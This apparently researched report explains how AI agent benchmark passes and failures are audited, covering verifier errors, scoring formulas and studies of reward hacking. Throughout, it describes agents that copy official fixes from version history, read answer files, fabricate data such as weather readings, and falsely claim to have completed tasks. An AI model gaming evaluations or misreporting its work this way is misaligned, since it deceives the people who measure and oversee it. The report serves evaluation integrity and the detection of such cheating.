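In all four GPT 5.5 conditions, the agent had a support system called MASM, which compares each action's intended effect with what happened and keeps a running summary of progress. In two of them, the agent also had "Guide Text", which gave instructions about useful menus, required fields and things to check before finishing. The agent could take up to 15 or 25 actions per task, depending on the condition.

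The original WebArena checks scored all the runs. People then reviewed every GPT 5.5 run that the checks had failed. They changed a failure to a success only if the recorded evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. They gave the most weight to the state of the website, followed by screenshots, the results of the agent's actions and its final answer. Reviewers could use the agent's own summary to find evidence, but not to override what the website showed.

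| GPT 5.5 condition | Original score | Corrected score | Failures changed to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASM, 15 actions | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| MASM and Guide Text, 15 actions | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| MASM, 25 actions | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| MASM and Guide Text, 25 actions | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

Qwen3.5 9B passed 23 tasks (13.9%) without MASM and 31 (18.8%) with it. Nobody reviewed its failures, so the table can't be used to compare Qwen's scores with GPT 5.5's corrected scores.

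Across the four GPT 5.5 conditions, reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures, or about 10%, which is at the low end of the interval from the 23 WebArena runs in the earlier audit. The difference could easily be due to chance, the choice of tasks or how the two agents worded their answers.

Some correct answers failed because they contained harmless extra words or listed items in a different order when order didn't matter. Other agents made the right change, but the final rule didn't count it. A third group of agents reached a valid result but then ended the run with an invalid command. Whether this third group should pass depends on the purpose of the test. A person who only wanted a route or a price would have it, but a company that runs the agent without supervision also needs the agent to stop properly.

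The reviewers still counted unfinished work as failure. In one task, for example, the agent entered the correct dates for a February sales report but stopped without running it. Among the 102 runs that still counted as failures in the strongest condition, the most common cause was scrolling up and down without finding anything new (32 runs). Seven of those agents reported that they had completed 100% of the task, so it would be unsafe to correct scores based on an agent's account of its own work.

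The corrections also make the extra actions look less harmful. With MASM alone, the original score fell by six tasks when the limit rose from 15 to 25 actions, but the corrected score fell by one. Gan and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so even the six-task drop could be due to chance.

The audit reports no agreement rate for its reviewers. It also found one task where changes from an earlier run may have affected the result and one where the guide may have revealed too much of the answer. The agents scored far below the best reported results on the full WebArena. A stronger agent may make fewer formatting mistakes, or it may more often reach unusual solutions that the checks don't recognize.

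### Auditing only the failures

Neither of the two later audits reviewed any passes, so they can't show how often the verifiers passed runs that should have failed. Dong and colleagues state this limit. It matters particularly for the WebArena-Lite scores, because reviewing only failures can raise a score but never lower it.

Correcting wrong failures added 12 passes to the 51 recorded for the best WebArena-Lite condition, bringing its score to 38.2%. That score is not corrected for wrong passes, so the true success rate could be lower. If the recorded passes were as unreliable as the WebArena passes in AgentRewardBench, about 11 of the 51 would be wrong, almost cancelling the gain. This is not an estimate of the real score, because the agents and tasks differ.

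An audit of failures alone also can't establish a verifier's overall accuracy, because a verifier that passed everything would have no wrong failures to find. An audit of passes alone has the same problem, so reviewers need to sample both groups. Small samples are much better at revealing a serious problem than at ruling one out. If reviewers find no errors in 50 randomly chosen passes, the true error rate among passes could still be about 6%.

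### Checking how the agent got there

A verifier can also prevent some errors by checking what happened during the run. WebArena Verified checks network requests. WebPageBench checks typed interface events, which are records of the agent's interactions with a page, labelled by kind. ClawBench intercepts the final request and checks what the agent was about to submit, which also allows it to test purchases without buying anything.

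The table shows how these methods apply to some of the exploits and errors that affect WebArena. The entries are inferred from how the methods work, not from test results.

| What the agent does | Network requests | Interface events | Final request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have changed a price but never submits the change | Caught | Caught if submission is required | Caught |
| Displays the expected text on a fake page | Caught if the real site must receive a request | Caught if the events must come from the real site | Caught if the request must go to the real site |
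| Opens the target page by typing its address | Caught only if the check covers the previous page | Caught if the check requires menu clicks | Missed if the final request is the same |
| Makes the right change and an unwanted one | Missed unless the check looks for extra changes | Missed unless the check looks for extra actions | Missed if the unwanted change came earlier |
| Copies a stored answer to a question | Missed if the check covers only the answer | Missed if the check covers only the answer | Missed if the submitted answer is correct |

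Stricter checks on the route an agent takes can also create new wrong failures. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* gives an example in which the agent must reach a product page from the shop's search results. An agent that found the same product through a category menu would fail. That is reasonable if the task explicitly tests search, but not if the user only wanted to see the product. Checks on interface events can also wrongly fail an agent when the required sequence leaves out a valid alternative.

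Network requests don't show everything that happened on a page either. ServiceNow notes that they can't be used to verify how a page looks, whether it displays particular text, or whether something changed only in the browser. Some checks accept any matching request during the run. Under such a check, an agent could set the copper kettle's price to 35 dollars, change it back and still pass. Checking only the last request would catch that, but it might also fail an agent that saved the right price and then made a harmless second edit.

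Intercepting the final request shows exactly what the agent tried to submit, such as the quantity and delivery address in an order. It can't show that the website would have accepted the order, because the request never reaches the site. It also helps little when the task is a question and the agent answers with a sentence.

For those tasks, WebArena Verified still relies mainly on the answer. It checks the agent's reply in every task, but ServiceNow's *Evaluation* documentation says retrieval tasks may have no network check. A copied answer could therefore still pass. The network record might not show that the agent opened the answer file, because reading a local file doesn't require a request to a website. In the cancellations task, the record would show that the agent never opened the order list, but that affects the score only if the verifier requires the visit or someone reviews the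 passing run.

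## Classifying passing runs: an audit of 3,810 trajectories

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks and training data, published an audit of 3,810 runs that had all received full marks. They sorted the runs by whether the agent had shown the intended ability.

The runs came from five suites, which cover fixing code (SWE-bench Pro), writing tests for code (SWE Atlas TW), working at a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1), answering questions with external tools (MCP Atlas), and professional tasks such as reconstructing a robot model (Agents' Last Exam). None of these is a web-navigation benchmark, so although the method would work on web agents, the audit's rates can't be applied to them.

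### From a recorded pass to a label

A rule-based program first scans each trajectory for signs of known exploits, such as commands that read a project's version history, contact with outside websites, and access to files the grader depends on. If the agent read the version history, the program also compares what the agent saw with what it submitted. In one case, GPT-5.6 had opened the published fix for its assigned problem, and the program found a 78% overlap between the names in that code and the names in its submission. The scan only identifies possible evidence, and the judges read every trajectory, flagged or not.

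A language model, the primary judge, then reads the trajectory, the flags, the verifier's output and the agent's submission, and labels the pass legitimate, unearned or a violation. A violation is an unearned pass in which the trajectory shows deliberate exploitation that bears on the grade. The judge must treat a pass as legitimate unless it finds evidence to the contrary.

A second judge then tries to overturn the label. If the primary judge chose "legitimate", the second looks for a violation without seeing the first verdict. If the primary judge chose any other label, the second sees the verdict and the reasons for it, and checks whether the cited evidence supports that label. Seeing the reasons may make the second judge more likely to accept a mistaken accusation. When the two judges disagree, a different model makes the final decision. Luo and colleagues report that disagreement changed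 the label in 7.9% of cases.

Finally, a program links each violation to the part of the benchmark that made it possible, so that someone can repair it.

### Three tests for a violation

To label a run a violation, the judge needs direct evidence of a mechanism, of intent and of relevance to the grade. The mechanism is a specific way of bypassing or manipulating the evaluation, or a deliberate misrepresentation of the work. Intent means the agent knowingly chose that mechanism. The judge doesn't need separate evidence of intent when the act itself is deceptive. Relevance means the mechanism affected the grading or the submitted answer, or the agent meant it to.

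The table applies these tests to three invented web runs. In two of them the agent must name the customer with the most cancellations, and in the third it must set the copper kettle's price to $35.

| What the agent does | Mechanism | Intent | Relevance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the answer file and replies "Samantha Jones" | Reads the reference answer | Goes to the file and copies from it knowingly | Submits the copied name | Violation |
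| Sees the name twice on the first page of orders and guesses, correctly, without checking the rest | None | None | The guess is the graded answer | Unearned |
| Sends the shop's server the request that the "Save" button would send | Depends on the permitted routes | Depends on what the agent knew about them | The request changes the graded price | Depends on the rules |

The guessing run's label could change if the agent also claimed to have counted every order, because misrepresenting its work can be a mechanism. Luo and colleagues classified two MCP Atlas runs with false claims differently. In the first, a request for past weather data failed, and the agent made up temperatures, attributed them to Japan's weather agency and used one in its graded calculation. They labeled this a violation. In the second, a page returned only its opening sentence, but the agent claimed that the page confirmed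 an artwork's place in a list. They labeled this pass unearned but not a violation, because nothing showed that the false claim had earned the credit.

The answer-file run is also hard to classify if the agent opens the file but then counts the orders anyway and gets the same name. Under the general definition, an intention to affect the grade is enough for relevance, but the audit's detailed catalogue requires an actual effect for this kind of exploit. Under the catalogue, the run would probably be a "gaming attempt", which is unearned but not a violation. Yet the agent did count the orders, so the pass could reasonably be considered legitimate. A rerun without the file, as in a test of success provenance, would help settle this.

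The catalogue has 14 categories of violation, and some cover much more than what most people would call cheating. For example, Fable 5 needed the start date of a malaria study but used the date from a study it had noted was about Ebola. This was careless, but the agent didn't break into anything or look for the benchmark's answer.

An unearned pass can also contain good work. One agent wrote all seven tests that a task required, and they ran successfully, but it put them in a new file instead of the existing one that the grading criteria named. The agent was able to write the tests, even though its work didn't meet the full requirements.

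### What the audit found

Violations were most common on SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI itself created. The last column gives the integrity gap, the share of passes that were unearned, including violations. Results are per task, and a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt on it was a violation.

| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Passed tasks counted | Violations | Integrity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
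| Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Fable 5 | 49 | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 1.9% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.1 Codex had almost no violations, but nearly three in ten of its passes still didn't show the intended ability. A report that counted only deliberate exploitation would miss most of these passes, so the two rates need separate columns.

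On the other four suites, no model's violation rate exceeded 12.8%. The full counts for all models add up to 196 violations among 3,391 passed tasks (5.8%), plus another 117 passes (3.5%) that were unearned for other reasons. SWE-bench Pro accounts for 138 of the 196 violations, and without it the rate falls to about 2%.

SWE-bench Pro's tasks come from real software projects, and some test environments included the project's later history, which contained the official fix. An agent could find the fix with two ordinary commands. Web tasks rarely have an equivalent history, but an agent could find the answers in a stored answer file or a published copy of the benchmark.

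MCP Atlas is probably the closest of the five suites to web work, because its agents look up information in outside sources. Its 1,937 passed tasks included 9 violations and 52 other unearned passes. If web agents behave similarly, an auditor should expect more unsupported answers and weak checks than deliberate exploits. But MCP Atlas agents use tools instead of operating web pages, so this is only a rough guide.

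GPT-6 Astra may have had fewer chances to cheat, because Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same access to project histories or the internet. Its 0% therefore doesn't show that it would ignore a visible answer, and the researchers decline to attribute the drop to better alignment. The rows also cover different sets of passed tasks, which affects comparisons between models.

### Can the labels be trusted?

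To check the labels, two of the paper's authors independently labelled 39 of the runs. They agreed on whether a pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 cases (87.2%), but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Both figures can be right because almost all the runs in the sample were unearned. Luo and colleagues don't publish the breakdown, but they say the same author was harsher in every disagreement. Only one set of counts fits that statement and their other figures.

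| | Other author: legitimate | Other author: unearned |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher author: legitimate | 1 | 0 |
| Harsher author: unearned | 5 | 33 |

The formula for kappa is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. One author labelled 38 of the 39 runs unearned, and the other labelled 33 unearned. Labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree about 82.8% of the time. The two authors agreed on 87.2% of the runs, which is 4.3 points above chance out of a possible 17.2, so kappa is about 0.25.

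Kappa tends to be low when one label dominates, so it can be 0.25 even when the authors agree about most runs. The low value does show that the sample provides little evidence about legitimate passes. The authors agreed on only one of the six runs that at least one of them called legitimate.

They agreed on the full three-way label in 31 cases (79.5%), with a higher kappa of 0.54. The automated pipeline gave the same label in all 31. This is a good result, but it excludes the eight runs on which the authors disagreed and includes only one legitimate pass. The other 30 were unearned passes or violations.

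The sample therefore reasonably supports the pipeline's verdicts that a pass was unearned, especially where the trajectory contains a command that opened the official fix. It provides very little evidence for the "legitimate" label, which applies to about 90% of the passed tasks. The pipeline could be missing many unearned passes, and the true integrity gap could be larger than reported. To find out, reviewers who hadn't seen the verdicts would need to check a random sample of the passes labeled legitimate.

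### Repairing a task and testing the repair

After an auditor finds a violation, the benchmark's maintainers can try to prevent it from happening again. In Luo and colleagues' procedure, they make the smallest change that blocks the exploit, rebuild the task, replay the recorded exploit against it, and check that the reference solution still passes. Then they rerun agents on the repaired task and send any new passes to the same judges.

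The last step is necessary because a replay tests only one route to the information. The team calls the blocking of a recorded exploit "route closure". The stronger result, "empirical channel closure", means that no fresh attempt reaches the protected information by any route.

In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had used the version history to read material the task was meant to withhold. After the team removed that part of the history, replaying the agent's command no longer worked. But a readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts read it. The team deleted the copy and ran another round with two models. No attempt reached the withheld material, and one passed legitimately.

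A repair also has to change something the running test uses. In another task, the configuration included a field that named the official fix, but the harness did not use that field, so deleting it would have looked like a repair without having any effect. The team had to remove the fix from the history inside the agent's environment.

Blocking individual addresses can fail for a similar reason. In a robot-modelling task from Agents' Last Exam, three models had downloaded a published description of the robot from different places, so the team blocked all external network access instead of listing every copy. In three new attempts per model, the only pass was one by Fable 5. The judges found that it had worked out the robot's joints from the supplied shapes. The task was therefore still possible, but much harder than the original passes suggested.

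WebArena's answer files present the same problem. Blocking local files in the browser would close the route BenchJack used, but an agent with internet access might still find the answers in the public configuration file online. A maintainer who only replayed the original exploit would see it fail and might conclude that the answers were safe.

A few fresh attempts are weak evidence that no route remains. If an agent had a one-in-seven chance of finding a leftover copy on each attempt, four attempts would all miss it about 54% of the time. The team repaired only three tasks and presents them as a demonstration of the method. It doesn't consider a repaired task ready for reuse if nobody passes it legitimately, since the repair may have made the task impossible.

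### Exposure, engagement and misleading credit

Scale AI's labels describe passing runs. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the benchmark's faults from the agent's behaviour. Its auditing system, HackDetect, identifies what shortcut the benchmark made available (exposure), how the agent used it (engagement) and whether the score overstates the agent's ability as a result (misleading credit).

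Engagement with the shortcut has four levels: the agent doesn't use it, benefits from it without looking for it, uses it deliberately, or builds a method around it. A language model proposes the labels and has to cite specific events, files and grading records. A program rejects any citation to something that isn't in the record.

The scheme works well on AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 research and engineering tasks. Shao and colleagues found an exposure in 24 of them. They describe this in the abstract as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", but their audit shows that agents solved some of the 24 without using the shortcut.

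In one of these tasks, the agent had to find a fast way to match records between two tables. The expected result was in a folder that the agent could read, but the agent wrote a working program without using it. In another, the agent had to search for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts a list. The best known answer is public, and the agent submitted it without any recorded search. Both tasks exposed an answer, but only the sorting network result earned misleading credit. The count of 24 tasks therefore measures how often AutoLab offered a shortcut, whether or not an agent took it.

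An agent can receive misleading credit without intending to or even using a shortcut. In WildClawBench, an agent read a book chapter, stopped without writing the summary and received full marks for an empty file. HackDetect classifies this as misleading credit with no engagement. Under Scale AI's scheme, it would probably be an unearned pass but not a violation.

The two schemes would probably classify the agent that guesses "Samantha Jones" differently. Scale AI's judges could call this pass unearned because the agent skipped the count. HackDetect probably wouldn't flag it, because it looks for shortcuts in the benchmark and a lucky guess doesn't need one. The number of bad passes an audit finds therefore depends partly on whether the auditor is looking for flaws in the benchmark or gaps in the agent's work.

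HackDetect also covers errors that lower scores. In one AutoLab task, inconsistent settings could force a score of zero whatever the agent did. Scale AI's audit starts from passing runs, so it would not include such a run.

When a comparison is available, Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut as G = S_exploit − S_intended, the score with the shortcut minus the score without it. In their five cases, G ranges from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1. The lowest value comes from Frontier Science, a set of scientific research questions. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. The difference is 0.447, so G may come from comparing these two groups, in which case part of it could reflect easier questions in one group.

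In a hand-labelled sample of Frontier Science runs, HackDetect flagged 31, 29 of them correctly, but missed 9 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from the source. Its count for that benchmark is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. On Hy-BrowseComp Pro, Tencent's internal web-research suite, it flagged only 3 of 300 runs. This is the study's most relevant result for web agents, but it comes from one private set of questions, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for public benchmarks whose answers are online.

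### Planting shortcuts that a program can detect

Researchers can plant a shortcut and record whether an agent uses it, instead of asking a judge to interpret an old run. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with text games such as Wordle and Battleship. Its agents get a simulated file system that contains, depending on the game, a hidden solution, source code with a usable bug, or the opponent's private instructions. A program marks a hack whenever the agent opens the solution, exploits the bug, or reads or changes the opponent's instructions.

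The test covered 12 models and 21 games, with three consecutive games per run. The hack rate averaged 17.2% and ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. It also varied by shortcut, from 3.8% for changing the opponent's instructions to 34.8% for exploiting a bug. A model that ignores one kind of shortcut may still use another, so a single test can't establish that it is generally honest.

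In further experiments with five models, hack rates usually rose as the games got harder, so an auditor who can't review every pass might want to start with the hardest tasks. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rates but didn't eliminate hacking.

This method gives a more certain answer about what happened, but it doesn't fully settle whether the agent meant to cheat. The leaderboard's prompts told agents to follow the game's rules without saying whether they could read other files, so an agent that opens the solution might be cheating or just looking around. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point out that some models recognised in their reasoning that they were cheating, and that some used the same hack repeatedly. The program also counts reading the solution as a hack even if the agent doesn't use it, although HackDetect would not class that as misleading credit.

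Roth and colleagues leave web agents to future work. A web version could put a private answer page on a copy of the shop and log every visit. If the page gave a wrong answer, the reply would also show whether the agent had copied it. This test would measure how agents behave around that page, but it couldn't show which existing WebArena passes were unearned.

### Should agents use a site's internal interfaces?

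Many websites have an internal interface, or API, that their pages use to exchange data with the server. When a shop employee changes a price in a form and presses "Save", for example, the page may send a request with the new price. An agent with the right tools could send that request without opening the form.

Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026), in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, argue that agents should work this way because web pages are designed for people, and an agent that has to interpret menus and buttons wastes time and breaks when the design changes. In their tests of information requests on 94 websites, direct calls that their system had already learned took 0.95 seconds on average, compared with 3.40 seconds for scripted browser automation. They also cite work by Song and colleagues, in which agents that could both browse and use APIs outperformed browsing-only agents by more than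 24% on WebArena.

The speed comparison favours direct calls because it excludes the time spent discovering them. In a separate test on 20 new sites, discovery and the first call took a median of 8.2 seconds. Tham works for Unbrowse AI, whose system charges fees for finding these interfaces. Tham and colleagues accept that calling a site's internal interface without the site's agreement is legally and ethically unclear.

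Still, their argument is convincing when the purpose is to get work done. A shop owner who wants a kettle repriced probably doesn't care whether the agent clicked a button or sent a request directly, provided it had permission and didn't cause side effects. Treating every direct request as cheating would penalise an agent for being efficient.

If a benchmark is meant to test navigation, however, a direct request to the server is a shortcut even if it makes exactly the right change. It shows that the agent can use that server's interface, but not that it can find the product, understand the form or notice a warning. Those abilities matter on sites where internal requests are unavailable or forbidden, and when a person wants to watch the agent's work on the screen.

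Results from a related task show how much the kind of access a model is allowed can affect its score. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find bugs in 102 web applications. The table shows Claude Opus 4.7's results with three kinds of access. The first score is the share of known bugs it found, and the second is the share of its reports that matched known bugs, both averaged across applications.

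| Permitted access | Known bugs found | Reports that matched known bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and keyboard | 32.94 | 27.83 |
| Scripts that control the browser | 42.57 | 38.30 |
| Source code only, without opening the application | 35.87 | 10.60 |

None of these methods is cheating, because the researchers chose each one openly, but the three sets of scores measure different abilities. Agents that read the source code found slightly more of the known bugs than agents that used the mouse and keyboard, but they also produced many more reports that matched no known bug. Finding bugs is a different task from navigating a site, so these differences don't predict how large the effect is on WebArena.

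Capable models may also choose the less visible route when both are available. When Hong and colleagues let models use both scripts and simple browser actions such as clicks, Claude Opus 4.7 mostly used scripts, while GLM-5V-Turbo, a weaker model, mostly used the simple actions. A benchmark that offers both without a rule for which to use could test navigation in one agent and programming in another.

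### Setting the permitted routes before the audit

The benchmark's purpose determines which routes should count. The table gives one reasonable set of rules for the copper kettle task.

| How the agent changes the price | If the test is about getting work done | If the test is about using the visible page |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the product through the menus and edits the form | Counts | Counts |
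| Types the address of the edit page, then edits the form | Counts | Counts only if finding the page isn't part of the test |
| Runs a script that fills in and submits the form | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Sends an authorised request directly to the server | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Displays "35.00" on a fake page without changing the price | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

WebArena's standard actions rule out some of these routes, since the agent can type an address but has no separate tool for sending a request that changes a price. The question matters more when developers add scripts or APIs. "Page internals" also needs a precise definition, because WebArena can give the agent a page's HTML as part of its normal observation. A ban on reading the code behind a page would therefore forbid something the benchmark provides.

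Auditors can change the result if they choose the rules after reading the trajectories. Suppose two agents each pass 60 of 100 tasks, one using direct requests in 20 of its passes and the other in 2. The agents tie if direct requests are allowed, but their scores drop to 40 and 58 if the auditor disallows them. The lower scores may be too harsh, since the agents could have passed some of those tasks by clicking if they had known they had to. For a fair comparison, the auditor would tell both agents the rule and rerun the affected tasks.

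Judging intent also depends on the rules the agent had at the time. An agent that sends a direct request after reading "use only the visible page" has knowingly broken a rule. Without that instruction, the same action might still be an unearned pass in a navigation test, but it would be poor evidence of deliberate exploitation. Shao and colleagues begin each audit by reconstructing the intended task, the permitted resources and the information the agent shouldn't have. If the benchmark's makers haven't written these down, the auditor has to guess what they meant.

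The rules therefore need to be in the agent's instructions as well as in the auditor's guide. Where possible, the harness should also block forbidden routes and record the agent's requests. Otherwise, the auditor might not be able to tell whether a pass came from a script submitting the price form or a person pressing "Save".

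## How audited scores change comparisons between agents

After auditors label an agent's passes as earned or unearned, they still have to decide how the unearned ones affect its score. That decision can change which agent ranks first, even when everyone agrees on the labels.

### Four ways to calculate a pass rate

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks once each and the verifier records P passes. An audit finds that U of the passes were unearned and that the verifier wrongly recorded R successes as failures. The table gives four pass rates an auditor could report for two invented agents on WebArena's 812 tasks. Agent A has 500 passes, 60 of them unearned, and agent B has 470, 10 of them unearned. For the last row, suppose a tenth of each agent's recorded failures were wrong (31 for A and 34 for B), about the share that Gan and colleagues found on WebArena-Lite.

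| Pass rate | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | P / N | 61.6% | 57.9% |
| Strict | (P − U) / N | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| Unearned runs discarded | (P − U) / (N − U) | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| Corrected both ways | (P − U + R) / N | 58.0% | 60.8% |

Agent A leads on the raw rate, agent B leads on the strict rate, and A leads if the auditor discards the unearned runs. If the auditor corrects both kinds of error, B leads as long as the two agents have similar numbers of wrong failures. A would lead if it had at least 21 more wrong failures than B, which could happen if the checks often rejected the way A worded its answers.

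The last formula counts every wrongly recorded failure as a pass. This is correct when the agent completed the task and the verifier missed it. If the task was broken, the run doesn't show whether the agent could have completed a working version, so it is fairer to remove the task from every agent's score.

### What each rate assumes

The first three rates differ in what they imply about the tasks with unearned passes. Let q be the share of those tasks that the agent would have passed properly if the shortcut hadn't existed. Leaving wrong failures aside, its pass rate would then be:

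(P − U + qU) / N

Setting q to 1 gives the raw rate, so an auditor who leaves the score unchanged assumes that the agent could have done all of these tasks. Setting q to 0 gives the strict rate, which is right only if the agent would have failed them all. Discarding the runs is equivalent to assuming that the agent would have passed these tasks at the same rate as the others, because substituting q = (P − U) / (N − U) gives the third formula in the table.

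The strict rate, which counts shortcut runs as failures, understates the ability of an agent that takes shortcuts to save time on tasks it could do anyway. Discarding those runs overstates the ability of an agent that takes shortcuts when it is stuck, because it removes tasks the agent would have failed. For example, if an agent can pass 50 of 100 tasks without shortcuts and takes shortcuts on 20 of the others, discarding those 20 runs raises its score from 50% to 62.5% (50 of 80), even though the auditor caught every shortcut.

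If agents A and B could each have properly passed the same share q of their tasks in question, they tie when 440 + 60q = 460 + 10q, or q = 0.4. A is ahead if q is higher, and B if it is lower. An auditor who can't estimate q can still report this threshold, along with each agent's range from the strict rate to the raw rate, which is 54.2% to 61.6% for A and 56.7% to 57.9% for B.

### Rerunning the agents on a repaired benchmark

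The maintainers can measure q instead of assuming it by repairing the benchmark and rerunning the agents. Suppose A then passes 18 of its 60 affected tasks and B passes 6 of its 10. A's total is 458 (56.4%) and B's is 466 (57.4%), so B leads by one percentage point.

Rerunning only the affected tasks takes 70 runs, compared with 1,624 for both agents on the full benchmark. But it can slightly favour the agent that cheated more, because an agent that tries a task honestly, fails and then takes a shortcut gets a second honest attempt in the rerun, while an agent that fails and stops does not. Rerunning both agents on every task avoids this problem and also shows whether the repair changed the difficulty of other tasks.

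Both agents need to be run on the repaired benchmark. If only one is, its new score and the other agent's old score come from different benchmarks. The same problem makes Operator's WebVoyager scores hard to compare.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far, U has been the true number of unearned passes. In practice, a judge flags some number F, which can include false alarms and leave out cases it missed. Let s be the share of unearned passes that the judge flags, and f the share of legitimate passes that it flags by mistake. Then:

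F = sU + f(P − U)

Solving for U gives:

U = (F − fP) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge flagged 60 of A's passes and 10 of B's, and that it catches 80% of unearned passes and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate ones. The estimated number of unearned passes is (60 − 10) / 0.78, or about 64, for A and (10 − 9.4) / 0.78, or about one, for B. The strict rates become 53.7% and 57.8%, and B's lead grows from 2.5 points to 4.1.

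B's estimate falls so far because a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about nine flags among 470 honest passes. Without the correction, B would lose credit for passes it had probably earned. If F is smaller than fP, the formula gives a negative number, and the auditor should treat U as zero and check whether the false-alarm rate applies to that agent.

To measure s and f, people have to label some of the passes, including passes the judge didn't flag. Luo and colleagues' check of 39 runs can't be used to measure these rates because it contains almost no legitimate passes.

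An auditor can also estimate U from two samples, one of flagged passes and one of unflagged passes. If a share p of the flagged passes and a share m of the unflagged ones are unearned, then U = pF + m(P − F). Most of the uncertainty can easily come from the second term. Suppose reviewers check 50 of A's 440 unflagged passes and find one unearned. The best estimate is about nine unearned passes among the 440, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 46. A's strict score trails B's by only 20 tasks, so the reviewers would need a larger sample to determine which agent ranks higher.

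Error rates can also differ between agents. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on hacking challenges and found that their LLM judge missed more cheating in transcripts of over 100 messages. They added a program to detect telltale commands, such as a search for files named "flag" 200 steps into a run. With the judge alone, an agent that worked in long runs would have appeared to cheat less than one that cheated equally often in short runs. Auditors should therefore measure s and f separately for each agent.

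The same sampling works for wrong failures, with reviewers checking failed runs instead of passing ones.

### Comparing agents task by task

Auditors often calculate a confidence interval for each agent and check whether the intervals overlap. This check can miss a real difference when both agents attempted the same tasks.

On the engineering benchmark *OWE-Bench*, for example, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 54.6% (95% interval 46.2% to 63.0%), and GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2% (36.5% to 51.9%). The intervals overlap, and if the scores came from unrelated sets of tasks, the interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 22 points. A task-by-task comparison gave a narrower interval for Fable's lead, 3.7 to 17.1 points. Much of the variation in each model's scores comes from differences in task difficulty, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task removes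 the variation they share.

When each task is scored pass or fail, only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed affect the comparison. If A alone passed b tasks and B alone passed c, then B's lead is (c − b) / N, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c) / N. The table shows two ways the invented agents could have reached their strict totals of 440 and 460.

| Overlap between the agents | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Neither passes | B's lead, with 95% interval |
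|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 400 | 40 | 60 | 312 | 2.5 ± 2.4 points |
| Smaller | 320 | 120 | 140 | 232 | 2.5 ± 3.9 points |

The interval for B's lead narrowly excludes zero in the first case but includes it in the second. The intervals should be somewhat wider, because many WebArena tasks share a template.

Agents also get different results when they repeat a test. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* reran three setups on 224 tasks from VisualWebArena, a companion to WebArena whose tasks involve images. Between 12% and 14% of the tasks changed outcome, although the average score moved by only 0.9 to 2.2 points. The study concludes that on a test of that size, a lead of less than about four points between single runs could plausibly be due to chance.

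By the same calculation, the threshold for 812 tasks would be about two points if a similar share of them changed outcome. B's 2.5-point lead under strict scoring would exceed that threshold, but A's 1.1-point lead with the unearned runs discarded would not.

### Corrections to published scores

Few audits of web agents report scores before and after removing unearned passes, so most of the examples below come from other kinds of benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports an audit by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models of its largest language model on command-line tasks. For Luo and colleagues' audit, the table counts tasks with violations as failures, using their reported totals for each model.

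| Benchmark | Web benchmark? | Audit | Correction | Effect on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, forum subscriptions | Yes | *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* | 6 successes removed | One clear lead became uncertain |
| WebArena, forum subscriptions | Yes | *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* | None of 37 successes removed | None |
| OWE-Bench | No | *OWE-Bench* | 8 of 2,912 scores set to zero | No rank changed |
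| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | No | *K2-Horizon* | 70.2% to 66.9% | Rank unchanged, but rivals not audited |
| Cybench, 23 tasks | No | Kouremetis and colleagues | Average of 41.5% to 26.1% | Large changes in order |
| SWE-bench Pro, 70 tasks | No | Luo and colleagues | Fable 5: 74.3% to 18.6%; Fable 5.1: 51.4% to 45.7% | Order reversed |

### State left behind by earlier runs

The VisualWebArena correction concerns nine tasks that check the list of forum subscriptions on a copy of Reddit. The benchmark's reset setting had no effect on this site, so subscriptions carried over. The auditors looked for successes in which the agent never visited the forum it was supposed to join. The study's counts for each setup add up to six such cases among 37 successes on these tasks.

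The study compared ways of presenting pages to a model, so its "agents" were the same model with different inputs. Three of the six unearned successes came from one small model, Gemma-3-4B, when it read each page as a text list of elements. On 203 Reddit tasks, this setup had originally passed eight, compared with two when the model also saw an annotated screenshot. Removing the three unearned successes cut the text list's lead from 3.0 points to 1.5, and the 95% interval now included zero, so a tie could no longer be ruled out. The conclusions of the other five recalculated comparisons did not change.

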